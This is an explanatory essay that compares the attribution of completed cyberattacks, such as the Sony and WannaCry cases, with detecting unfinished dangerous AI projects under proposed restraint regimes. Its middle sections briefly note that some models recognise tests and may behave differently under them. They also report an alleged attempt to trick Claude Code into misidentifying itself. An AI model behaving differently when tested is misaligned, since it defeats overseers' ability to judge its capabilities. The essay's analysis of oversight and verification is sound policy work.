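# Attributing an AI project still under way and attributing a completed cyberattack

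## How a completed cyberattack is attributed, and what changes when the target is an unfinished AI project

Attribution means finding out who is responsible for an act, with a stated degree of confidence. The term is used mostly in computer security. A hacker can send an attack through other people's machines and sign it with a false name, so victims often know in detail what happened but not who did it. Governments and security companies have developed methods for identifying attackers, and they now name culprits in public fairly often.

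Several proposals would stop states or companies from building AI systems that endanger everyone else, some by treaty and some by threat. Any such arrangement, called a restraint regime here, has to identify the builder while the system is still unfinished and has not yet hurt anyone. Cyber attribution is the obvious source of methods, but those methods were developed around completed attacks, meaning hostile operations whose effects a victim can examine. An ongoing project, meaning an effort to build a dangerous capability that has so far done no harm, gives an investigator much less to start from.

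### Three answers to "who did it?"

Herbert Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (2016) describes an invented case. Someone takes control of a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco through a computer in Arkansas. The Arkansas computer belongs to Karen, who is 84 and knows nothing about the intrusion. The intruder broke into her computer from another one in Greece, which is operated by George, a Chinese citizen who belongs to a Russian crime group. The head of that group is a close friend of an officer in the FSB, Russia's security service. Over dinner two weeks earlier, the officer had complained to him about activity at a Defense Department site in San Francisco.

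One way to attribute a cyberattack is to identify the machine it came from. Investigators find the IP address (the number that routes internet traffic to a device or network) in the San Francisco computer's records, ask the internet provider which customer was using it, and search Karen's computer for signs of the next computer in the chain. With luck, they trace the attack to Greece. But they may be unable to continue if a provider has deleted its logs or a foreign government refuses to help.

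Attribution can also mean identifying a person. Tracing the attack to the Greek machine does not establish that George was typing, since somebody could have stolen his password. Investigators need other evidence for that. In Lin's story, US intelligence has infiltrated a private hackers' forum and finds a post from George, made eight days before the attack, asking about security at the San Francisco site.

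The last answer is the party ultimately responsible, and technical evidence may contribute very little to it. Lin thinks one could make a plausible case for Greece, China, the crime group or Russia. When a warship fires a missile, the ship's markings identify its state, and by convention that state answers for its navy unless it can show that the captain acted without authority. Hackers wear no insignia and no similar convention covers them, so choosing among the four is partly a political and legal judgement, even when the forensics are good.

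In *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, Rid and Buchanan (2014) describe attribution as a process on three levels. On the technical level, analysts ask how the intruders got in and what their code does. On the operational level, other analysts combine those findings with intelligence and political context to work out what kind of operation it was and what sort of organisation could have mounted it. On the strategic level, senior officials ask who is responsible and why, and what to do about it. Hypotheses pass up and down between the levels, and confidence usually falls on the way up. For example, analysts can establish how an intruder entered from a log file, but they can rarely determine a motive from it.

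In a 2014 indictment of five Chinese army officers, US prosecutors noted that the hackers' control servers were inactive at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, Shanghai time. Such a pattern is easy to fake, so analysts use it only as corroboration. Whoever wrote Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, would have needed centrifuges of the same model to test it on, which cut the list of suspects to a few governments.

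Rid and Buchanan also argue that there are more incidents than investigators, so how hard anyone looks depends largely on the damage done or threatened. A company that finds an intruder but no obvious loss may tighten its defences and never ask who it was.

### Working backward to Park Jin Hyok

The US case against Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer, is unusually well documented. In *Criminal Complaint*, a 172-page affidavit, FBI agent Nathan Shields (2018) argued that Park belonged to the group that attacked Sony Pictures in 2014, stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016, and caused the WannaCry outbreak of 2017.

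The investigation of the Sony attack started with a known event. On 21 November 2014, Sony executives received an email demanding money. Three days later, employees logged in and saw a message saying that hackers had taken the company's internal data. Thousands of computers stopped working, and Sony disconnected between 7,500 and 8,000 workstations to contain the spread. The studio was about to release *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to assassinate Kim Jong Un, and the hackers soon demanded that the studio stop showing the film.

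Sony shared a good deal of evidence with the FBI. The malware contained the names of about 10,000 Sony computers, so the hackers had probably spent weeks exploring the network. Server logs recorded a scan of a Sony website from a North Korean IP address on 22 September, two months before anyone noticed the attack. On one employee's hard drive, analysts found an email dated 25 September with a link to a program disguised as a video, which let the hackers in. The next day, Sony machines began contacting an address in China that was written into the program's code.

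The investigators then traced accounts connected to the 25 September message. Whoever opened the email account behind it had registered an invalid street address, which also appeared on five other accounts. One of those was associated with a Facebook page whose user had looked up employees of a cinema chain due to show the film, and someone had logged in to that page from North Korea. Most of the case consists of similar links, such as two accounts opened on the same device or one account listed as the recovery address for another. Few of these links prove much alone, but Shields argues that there are too many for coincidence. The attack also destroyed some of the evidence, because the malware overwrote the index that records where files sit on a disk, and investigators could not fully reconstruct the intrusion.

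WannaCry was ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. It appeared on 12 May 2017 and reached hundreds of thousands of computers in more than 150 countries; England's health service had to cancel and rebook 6,912 appointments. WannaCry's code connected it to the attack on Sony. Analysts found two earlier versions that had spread to few victims, and no sign that anyone had published their source code (the human-readable text programmers use to build and alter software), so whoever wrote the last version probably had private access to it. The earliest version contained a data table for disguising its traffic as ordinary encrypted web browsing, and malware recovered from Sony contained the same table. Shields adds a smaller clue, that on five days between 23 April and 12 May someone at a North Korean IP address visited the blog of a researcher who was analysing the Windows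 exploit that WannaCry then used to spread.

Carelessness connected Park to the case. The hackers ran many of their accounts under an invented name, "Kim Hyon Woo". One of these accounts stored a password-protected file that only one other account could open. That account was one of several that Park and his colleagues used under their own names at Chosun Expo, a company that Shields describes as a front for the North Korean government. Park had worked for the company in Dalian, China, and in 2011 his manager had emailed Park's résumé, with a photograph, to a client.

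US officials blamed unnamed North Korean hackers for the Sony attack before the end of 2014, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Charges North Korean Hacker for WannaCry and Sony Cyber Attacks* (2018). They may have had a head start, because the attribution reportedly drew on monitoring equipment that the United States had already placed in adversary networks, according to Lin. Naming one man took three and a half years, about 100 search warrants covering some 1,000 accounts, and roughly 85 formal requests to foreign countries. Shields signed the affidavit on 8 June 2018, and the charges became public on 6 September, according to TechTarget's *Lazarus Group hacker charged in WannaCry, Sony attacks* (2018).

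Even then, the evidence was stronger on the machines and accounts than on the person, because several people shared the accounts. Shields concludes that Park was a member of the conspiracy but does not establish what he personally did, and claims only "probable cause", the standard for an arrest warrant. PBS NewsHour's *North Korean programmer charged in Sony hack, WannaCry attack* (2018) reported that Park was probably in North Korea, so no trial was expected to test the claim.

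The role of the North Korean state remained the most open to dispute. On 19 December 2017 a US official attributed WannaCry to North Korea, while a British minister, speaking the same day, attributed it only to "North Korean actors". *Attribution of Cyber Operations*, by the international lawyers Mikanagi and Mačák, later examined whether the affidavit would support a legal claim against the state and found the evidence largely circumstantial. Park worked for a company, and the public record contained no government order to carry out the attacks and too little evidence that the government controlled them. Mikanagi and Mačák allow that further evidence could make a plausible case that the government directed the attacks. The evidence fell short partly because the affidavit was written to support a charge against one man, not a case against a government.

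In December 2014, North Korea denied responsibility for the cyberattack on Sony, and its spokesman added that the attack "might be a righteous deed" by sympathisers. North Korea did not dispute that the attack had happened. The argument was always about who had carried it out, and nobody involved had to prove that there had been an attack.

### What a restraint regime has to find out

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states deter one another from seeking superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, by threatening to sabotage any attempt. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The paper argues that a state seeking superintelligence endangers its rivals whether it loses control of the system or keeps control and dominates everyone else.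 Its rivals would therefore sabotage the project first, beginning with espionage and moving, if necessary, to covert tampering with the AI's training, then to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and as a last resort to missiles. Expecting this, no state would make the attempt. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that the great powers are already close to this position and could steady it by agreeing on the steps of escalation, building data centres far from cities and making them more transparent to rival states, though whether such a standoff would be stable is disputed.

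Other proposals would have governments agree to halt the most dangerous AI development, either immediately or as soon as tests reveal a hazardous capability, such as skill at hacking or the ability to operate without human direction. Hendrycks and colleagues, who summarise the idea this way, oppose it. They argue that no means of verification exists, so each party would suspect the others of continuing in secret and would continue too. Such a treaty therefore needs a way to tell who has stopped.

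Both MAIM and a treaty require somebody to act on an estimate of what somebody else is building. A rival acts under MAIM when it believes that a project poses an unacceptable risk, and the parties to a treaty would impose penalties when they conclude that one of them has broken the rules. If either arrangement works, the harm never happens, so investigators never get the evidence it would have left behind.

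The Sony case shows how useful that evidence was. As the victim, Sony had every reason to open its logs and hard drives to the FBI, whereas the best evidence about an AI project is on the premises of the people under suspicion. The attack had a date, so analysts knew which weeks to search, and the scan of 22 September stood out because of what followed it in November. Analysts have no such window for a project that may have been running for two years, or may not exist. The damage justified the 100 warrants and removed any doubt about hostile intent. The malware was also a fixed object, so several laboratories could take it apart and compare it with other samples without having to hurry.

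Lin describes a step that comes before attribution, which is deciding whether there is anything to attribute. For example, when an employee finds a spreadsheet missing from his computer, the support staff must first decide whether a colleague deleted it by mistake or an intruder deleted it through her account. At Sony, staff could tell within a morning that it was an intruder, because a threatening message appeared on the screen. With an unfinished AI project, this step makes up most of the inquiry.

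The main reason is dual use, meaning that the same thing serves both permitted and prohibited purposes. Chips and data centres that can train a dangerous system can also train a harmless one, or run a bank's software. Something similar was true of Park's employer before the attacks. Chosun Expo's programmers in Dalian built software for paying clients, some of whom knew whom they were hiring, and one of the North Korean addresses in the affidavit was used for both hacking and ordinary commercial work. An observer of that office in 2012 would have seen a small software contractor. The later crimes justified 85 requests for foreign help in obtaining its records.

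Investigators of a suspected project must therefore ask whether a dangerous project exists, what it can do now or will be able to do soon, and who directs it. A completed attack leaves mainly the last question, which is Lin's. If a private company is doing the work with a government's money or protection, outsiders will argue about the state's role much as the lawyers argued about Chosun Expo. This question could still be the easiest of the three, since a very large data centre usually has a known owner. But knowing the owner is of little use alone, because it does not reveal whether anything forbidden is happening inside.

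The contrast has exceptions. Rid and Buchanan observe that suspicion occasionally comes before an attack, when intelligence or the political situation points to one. North Korea had been threatening retaliation over *The Interview* since the summer of 2014, and repeated the threat in a letter to the White House in October. By then the scan was in Sony's logs and the hackers were already inside its network. Investigators pieced these warning signs together after 24 November, when they knew which company and which weeks to examine, whereas people monitoring an AI project would have to do so without that knowledge.

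Attribution can go wrong in two ways. A false positive is an accusation or alarm against someone who is not doing the prohibited thing, and a false negative is a failure to detect someone who is. Investigators of a completed attack can make both mistakes, but they know that an attack happened, which limits both. If the FBI had blamed the wrong country for the Sony attack, there would still have been a guilty party, and further evidence could have pointed to it. If the FBI had blamed no one, Sony would still have known about the attack and could have kept asking who did it. Someone who wrongly accuses an AI developer may be accusing it of something that nobody is doing, in which case no real culprit will turn up to correct the record. Missing a project is even harder to correct, because there may be no sign of the mistake until the system is finished.

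## The evidence an AI project leaves before it does harm

An AI project leaves traces long before it can hurt anyone. Its builders have to buy or rent chips, house them, pay for electricity and recruit people with the right skills. But ordinary companies do all of this too, so an investigator who finds such a trace has to consider who else might have left it. A trace may help establish that a dangerous project exists, what it can do or who directs it, but very few help with all three.

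### Chips, buildings and power

Only a handful of companies can make the specialised chips that advanced AI requires, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) advises governments to track the chips from the factory onward rather than hope to find secret data centres. Inspectors would count the chips in existing data centres, then use cameras, or hardware that reports each chip's location, to check that none were removed.

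Searching for buildings is less reliable, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites. A developer that isn't hiding its work would normally use a few large data centres, but a state evading a ban could use many unremarkable ones. Scher and Thiergart give 5,000 chips as an example of a modest holding that could contribute to a large run, and conclude that monitors may have to watch even fairly small sites.

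Chip records can show who bought computing power, and a shipment that disappears on its way to the declared buyer is a good reason to look for a hidden project. But the records show little about what the chips are for. A company might buy 50,000 chips to train a forbidden system, to run an existing model for customers, or to rent out. Even smuggled chips may be meant for ordinary uses, since US export controls stop Chinese companies from buying some advanced chips for any purpose.

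Outsiders can learn a good deal about who is responsible for a large data centre, but less about what its chips are doing. In June 2025 the intelligence company Strider and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US policy group, published the addresses, operating status, computing capacity and main stakeholders of China's 207 AI data centres, according to The Washington Times (2025). They also described a facility about 30 yards under the sea off Hainan and traced its backers' ties to the Chinese military and government. They reported that the facility supported chatbots based on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and could handle about 7,000 conversations a second. This is a commercial service, but from outside, a building full of chips running chatbots looks much like one full of chips training a new model.

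Electricity use shows that a building is busy. It might also help distinguish training from serving customers, because the two load the chips differently. Scher and Thiergart expect telling them apart to be difficult when a well-resourced state wants to disguise the work, but easier if inspectors can examine the operator's code for a while and learn the pattern of electricity use that each kind of work produces.

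### Research that fits in one machine

Physical evidence is more useful for detecting large training runs than for detecting the research behind them. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, asks how governments could enforce a ban on research that makes AI more capable, and cites a study of the innovations in two well-known models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers developed about half of those innovations with less computing power than eight Nvidia H100s provide, and a standard server holds eight of these data-centre chips. Scher describes a cluster of this size as more than an average consumer owns but "effectively undetectable", and knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters, though the paper does not examine that question closely. Universities and start-ups own many machines like this and use them for permitted work.

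The other half of the innovations took more computing power. Ideas also need to be tested at scale, because many that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, and several of the most important innovations bring different benefits at different scales. Researchers who want to advance the frontier therefore need bigger experiments as they go on, and these are easier to detect. This makes a secret project hardest to detect at the beginning, when there is the most time to stop it.

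Scher suggests that inspectors could review the code of training runs on large, monitored clusters for unpublished methods. Finding one would be a sign that someone had done research in secret and was now using a bigger computer to apply it. Inspectors would miss a builder who had a large secret data centre as well as a small one.

### Hiring, money and publications

Few people can advance frontier AI. Scher puts their number at tens of thousands, although estimates run from a few thousand to tens of millions depending on who is counted. An intelligence agency could plausibly notice if several dozen of the best left their jobs and stopped appearing in public. Financial records could reveal who was paying them, or who was renting chips through an intermediary. Such evidence can point to a project and its sponsor, but it gives only a rough idea of what the project can do. It is also easy to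 misread, because banks, robotics companies and hedge funds compete for the same people. DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer, which had ordinary commercial reasons to buy chips and hire mathematicians.

Scher guesses that a ban with criminal penalties would reduce frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. If the guess is right, a violator would have less legitimate activity to hide among. On the other hand, companies are working to automate AI research, and a project staffed by copies of an AI system would still need chips but would have almost nobody to recruit or pay.

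Publications are more informative about capability, because researchers usually report how well their methods worked. They also list their names and employers. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, already collects scientific literature to look for undeclared work, and Scher thinks the practice would transfer easily to AI.

In 2026, Reuters journalists reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents to find out how Chinese developers use the output of American models, as reported in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one paper, from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described how they had selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used these to train an Alibaba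 model further. The journalists could therefore learn who had done the work, and how, without relying on spies.

This works only while researchers are willing to publish. The Shanghai researchers had no reason to hide a common technique, but someone building a forbidden system would have strong reason to hide their work. So Scher expects open sources to help mainly against people who break the rules openly, perhaps because they object to the rules.

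### Intercepted communications

Someone who can read a project's messages may learn its purpose, which is rarely clear from its chips and buildings. An intercepted order from a ministry could settle who directs the project. The public record on the WannaCry attack contained no such order. Messages about test results would help establish capability.

States have long experience of monitoring each other's weapons programmes. Arms-control treaties from SALT I, the first US-Soviet agreement to limit nuclear missiles, to New START have explicitly allowed each side to monitor the other with its own satellites and sensors, and prohibited interference with them. Scher expects agencies to look for covert AI projects much as they have looked for covert weapons programmes, with intercepts and human sources, but to find it harder. Chips and data centres are the only inputs to AI with much of a physical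 footprint, and research needs relatively few chips, so agencies have fewer places to start looking.

Secrecy itself proves very little. Legitimate AI companies also encrypt their messages, use code names for unreleased models and hide their methods from competitors. Their employees may exaggerate in private, especially about how close they are to a breakthrough. A government that has a convincing intercept may not be able to show it to anyone without losing the source.

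### Insiders

Both of Scher's studies rate whistleblowers among the most promising sources. They need no new technology, and they can report on almost anything they have seen. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines what makes people come forward. It uses a random sample of 30 cases from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries. Beri and Baker spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, filling in 58 fields from interviews, news reports and academic work.

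At least 27 of the 30 whistleblowers were employees of the organisation they reported, and about as many knew the general scope of the wrongdoing. At least 26 seemed to have acted partly for moral reasons. People who expose their employers have an incentive to describe themselves that way, so Beri and Baker compared several accounts of each case before recording a motive. Grudges played a part in at least ten cases and money in eight, although very few whistleblowers had used a procedure that could have paid them.

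The whistleblowers often faced retaliation, most commonly harassment or dismissal. Between 17 and 20 of them did; the number is a range because the sources did not settle every case. At least four received death threats, and roughly half saw their careers damaged.

Thirteen of the cases involved governments, and six involved intelligence work, so even organisations that are very good at secrecy have leaked. But the sample includes only people who succeeded in exposing something. Famous cases are also overrepresented, and 73% of the cases took place in the United States. The sample therefore cannot show how often everyone inside a secret project stays silent, which is what the people running a restraint regime would most want to know. An employee of a covert state project in a country without independent courts might face much worse than dismissal. Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers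 and their families.

Whistleblowers may also report too late. At least 20 of the 30 whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, which is fast compared with many investigations but perhaps not compared with AI development. Half of the first reports went to someone inside the same organisation. Reporting internally is reasonable for an employee who has found unsafe machinery, but in a secret government programme it would warn the people breaking the rules. Most of the whistleblowers did eventually report to someone outside the organisation.

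An insider may also be wrong. Beri and Baker note that an employee could find it hard to judge whether an AI system is potentially dangerous before anyone has released or used it. An insider could therefore know that a project exists and who ordered it, but be unsure what it can do. Rewards may also attract weak tips. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the resulting penalties, received about 24,980 tips and complaints in its 2024 financial year and rewarded 47 people. Beri and Baker argue that false tips do little damage as long as investigators reject them. If companies expected false tips to get them punished even when they complied, they would have less reason to comply.

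### DeepSeek-R1 and the trouble with counting inputs

An investigator with no access to a model may try to work out how capable it is from the chips, money and staff used to build it. The surprise over DeepSeek in January 2025 shows how this can go wrong.

On 20 January DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before answering. Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* rated it level with OpenAI's o1, at a small fraction of the price. DeepSeek had built it with cheaper chips and, by its own account, about $6 million worth of computing. A week after the release, Nvidia's shares fell by 18% in a day, cutting the company's market value by $589 billion.

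Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, thought the US intelligence agencies had been "caught off guard", according to Mint's *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models* (2025). It is hard to know whether they were, because most of their work is classified. Some Pentagon employees had reportedly used DeepSeek's chatbot as early as autumn 2024, according to The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the DeepSeek Surprise*. Senior policymakers in both the Biden and Trump administrations nevertheless professed surprise.

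Before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, it told senior US officials that it believed it was four to six months ahead of the competition. DeepSeek caught up five months later. According to The Washington Times, Katrina Mulligan, who works on OpenAI's relations with the military and intelligence agencies, told a conference that the company had not expected a Chinese laboratory to be the first to match it.

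Outsiders knew that the project existed and that DeepSeek was running it, but they still underestimated what it could do. Institutional Investor's *Why DeepSeek's Models Blindsided U.S. Tech Illuminati and Market Whizzes* argued that nobody should have been surprised, because DeepSeek had published its research. Reading those papers might well have given an analyst a better estimate than counting DeepSeek's chips.

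Inputs are weak evidence of capability because better methods get more out of the same chips, and outsiders may know least about the best methods. Scher writes that even with full information, researchers have no strong basis for predicting how the inputs to AI development will affect a model's abilities. Outsiders may also miss some inputs. In September 2026, US agencies were still disputing DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million, arguing that it left out the cost of data the company had obtained by querying American models.

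Counting inputs is more useful for showing what a group cannot do. A group with one server cannot carry out a training run that needs thousands of chips. But that conclusion has to be revised whenever somebody finds a more efficient method, and the research behind that method may itself have been done on one server.

### When everyone knows the builder

In some cases the builder is already well known. Scher gives OpenAI and Anthropic as examples of organisations that inspectors would watch under a ban because of their expertise and resources. Outsiders know who runs these companies but not how powerful their unreleased models are.

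Often only the developers can tell officials about a project still under way. When OpenAI briefed officials about its lead, it was describing its own unreleased model. Companies have reason to exaggerate such a lead if they want investment or government support, and to play it down if they fear regulation. Scher considers requiring several employees from different divisions to sign statements that no forbidden research is under way. This would take little effort, but it would not stop a highly competent violator.

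Testing the model would be better, but the testers need access to it and need to be sure that the developer has not handed over a weaker one. Some models also show signs of recognising tests, and may behave differently when they do. Most importantly, a test can show that a model is able to do a dangerous task but not that it is unable to, because the testers may not have found the right way to ask. Scher writes that nobody can currently establish an upper limit on a model's abilities. Still, if an agreement had frozen both computing power and research, models should stop improving, so an unexplained gain in test results would be a reason to investigate.

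A rival government is unlikely to get even this much access openly, but it could try espionage. Former US officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that foreign spies were targeting American AI laboratories (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). They were concerned about stolen technology, but a spy who can copy a model can also find out what it does. Without such a source, a government considering sabotage under MAIM would know exactly whom to attack, but could judge only roughly whether an attack was needed, based on the company's public statements, chips and buildings.

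### The distillation advisory of September 2026

A recent US accusation against Chinese developers concerns distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, as the Shanghai researchers did with o1. A developer who queries an American model leaves records with the company that runs it, much as an intruder leaves records on a victim's server. The case falls between a completed cyberattack and an ongoing project because investigators can study the past queries, but the developer is still building its own models.

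On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, and said distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy. The companies allegedly hid their queries by sending them through cloud providers, resellers that conceal who the user is, and grey-market proxies known as "transfer stations". The agencies said the traffic switched automatically to another route when an American company blocked one.

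The agencies also matched companies to models. Moonshot, for example, allegedly used data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3. MiniMax supposedly tried to trick Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

Others had already made similar claims. In April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused mostly China-based actors of copying American models through proxy accounts, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The same month Toner (2026), a researcher and former OpenAI board member, told a Senate committee that there was "strong evidence" of Chinese companies using distillation on American models. Anthropic had alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude chatbot,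 according to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*. That is about 670 exchanges per account. One busy programmer could easily produce that many, so the case depends on showing that the accounts worked together.

Chan (2026) observed in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* that the advisory was more detailed than earlier US accusations. It is still much harder to check than the affidavit against Park Jin Hyok, in which Shields gave dates, network addresses and links between particular accounts. The entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot list the American models and the skills that the companies allegedly extracted, but not the account records behind them. In the DeepSeek entry, the agencies wrote that the company drew on twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but three of the twelve, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet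 4.5, came out in August and September 2025. This may be only a drafting error, but outsiders cannot tell from the entry.

Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that when US officials accused Moonshot of intellectual-property theft over Kimi K3 in July, experts pointed to a lack of evidence, and some drew attention to the model's technical innovations. On 30 September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

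None of the six companies answered requests for comment on the advisory, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, responded by urging Washington to stop making unfounded accusations and attributed China's progress to self-reliance. She also said she had not read the specific reports, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). Stan (2026) noted in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* that her answer addressed none of the allegations against particular companies.

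The commerce ministry, by contrast, called the accusations groundless but defended distillation as a normal technique that American companies also use, some of them on Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms. Chinese officials had defended the technique similarly in private talks in July. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitments, a US official told Reuters.

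Much of this argument, unlike the dispute over Sony, is about whether the conduct was wrong. Distillation is not illegal, and Chinese researchers have described it openly in their papers. The American companies' terms restrict using their models' output to build competing models, so a good part of the alleged offence is breaking those terms and hiding it.

Innocent customers can also resemble the accused. The agencies advised American companies to look for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and for unusually heavy use of a subscription. A software company that has just bought an AI assistant for its programmers might do both. The agencies also recommended subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive. The Next Web pointed out that a legitimate customer suspected by mistake would get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

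The agencies wrote that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". They did not claim that the government had ordered the campaigns or played any other part in them.

The evidence is weakest on dangerous capability. At best, query records show what a developer asked for and which answers it received, but not how much the developer's model learned from them. The skills that DeepSeek allegedly extracted included legal work, creative writing and carrying out tasks as an agent. AsiaOne reported that distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do and does not remove the need for advanced chips. People who agree that distillation is widespread disagree about how much it has helped. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one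 factor among several.

Anthropic has argued that models built through large-scale distillation are unlikely to keep the safeguards of the originals. If so, a weaker copy could be riskier than the model it came from. Someone would have to test the copy to find out, because the record of queries ends before the new model has learned anything from them.

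## From suspicion to probability when nothing has happened yet

Somebody must be responsible for a completed cyberattack, so ruling out one suspect increases suspicion of the others. Suppose investigators know that exactly one of three suspects did it, and each has a probability of one in three. If one turns out to have an alibi, the probability for each of the other two rises to one in two, although nobody has learned anything new about either of them. In Rid and Buchanan's Stuxnet example, ruling out the governments without the right centrifuges likewise increased suspicion of the rest.

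With suspected AI projects, there may be no guilty party, or several. Suppose three states each independently have a 10% chance of running a forbidden project. The chance that none of them is running one is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, so the chance of at least one project is about 27%. If inspectors clear one state, the other two stay at 10%, and the chance of at least one project falls to 19%. After an attack, clearing a suspect only moves suspicion to somebody else. A lone hacker's confession would also clear the other suspects, whereas proof that one state is building a forbidden system would leave the other two at 10%.

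In practice, proof that one state has a project might raise the probability that others do too, because real suspects are rarely independent. A state that learns of a rival's project has more reason to start its own. Clearing one suspect should probably lower suspicion of the others. After an attack, proof against one suspect lowers suspicion of the others, and clearing one raises it.

Some evidence makes a suspected project look more like a completed attack. Suppose a spy agency intercepts a message proving that at least one of the three states has a project, but not which. Each state's probability rises from 10% to 37%, and clearing one then raises the other two to 53% each. A missing shipment of chips has a similar effect because somebody must have it, although that doesn't prove anybody is guilty. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that the research group Epoch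 AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace many of the others, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for, and treat that number as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

### Hiding among other suspects

Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, used game theory to study what happens when attackers know that the victim may blame somebody else. Their model has one defender and several potential attackers. At most one attacker at a time gets a chance to strike, and it chooses whether to do so. The defender then receives an unreliable signal, which stands for everything the defender knows about the incident, such as the location of the servers and the style of the code. The defender then decides whether to retaliate, and against whom.

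An attacker weighs what it would gain from an attack against how much the attack would raise its risk of retaliation. Only the increase matters, because the defender might retaliate against the attacker by mistake even if the attacker did nothing. The defender benefits from punishing the guilty party but is worse off if it punishes an innocent one, so it retaliates only when it is sufficiently sure of a suspect's guilt.

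The model separates three kinds of error, and Baliga and colleagues give a real case of each. A false alarm is a signal of an attack that never happened. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported what looked like a Russian attempt to break into its voter database, but the party's Michigan branch had hired the hackers to simulate one. A missed detection is a real attack that goes unnoticed. Iranian engineers blamed the damage from Stuxnet on faulty parts, incompetence or domestic saboteurs. Misidentification means noticing a real attack and blaming the wrong party. In 1998 US investigators attributed intrusions into military computers to Iraq, and the government sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to originate, but the hackers were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

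To work out who is responsible, the defender uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence:

probability that A did it, given the signal = (chance that A attacks × chance that A's attack produces this signal) ÷ (chance of this signal from any cause, including no attack)

The chance that A attacks is a judgement about A's behaviour, which forensic work cannot supply. If another suspect, B, becomes more aggressive, the bottom of the fraction grows and A looks less guilty after the same signal. A then faces less retaliation and has more reason to attack, so one aggressive country makes all the others more aggressive. Russian military hackers who disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics used North Korean internet addresses, and Baliga and colleagues argue that North Korea's record made it a convenient country to imitate. In MIT News' *A better kind of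 cybersecurity strategy*, Wolitzky concluded that "focusing your attention on the most likely culprits could be a big mistake".

Better information can make matters worse. In one invented example, Israel and Saudi Arabia each have a one-in-three chance of getting an opportunity to attack Iran. Israel takes its opportunities 80% of the time and Saudi Arabia 50%. Iran retaliates only if it is at least 75% sure who attacked. Two-thirds of Israeli attacks produce an "Israeli signal", but so do one-third of Saudi attacks. Another third of Saudi attacks produce a "Saudi signal", which nothing else produces. Iran misses the remaining third of each country's attacks. When Iran sees the Israeli signal, the probability that Israel is responsible is 76%, just enough for Iran to retaliate.

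Suppose that Iran learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but that these produce the Saudi signal. The probability that a Saudi signal means a Saudi attack drops from 100% to 38%, so Iran stops retaliating after that signal. Saudi Arabia then attacks at every opportunity. More of the Israeli signals now come from Saudi attacks, so the probability that an Israeli signal means an Israeli attack falls to 62%. Iran stops retaliating against Israel too, and Israel also attacks whenever it can. As a result, Iran deters neither country, even though it detects more attacks than before.

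Baliga and colleagues prove that reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence, because each remaining alarm is more likely to be real. Detecting more attacks also always strengthens it if the defender can correctly identify the attackers, or if better detection doesn't affect identification. A defender can even benefit from no longer detecting attacks that it can't attribute to the culprit confidently enough to retaliate, because those attacks make it harder to judge everyone else.

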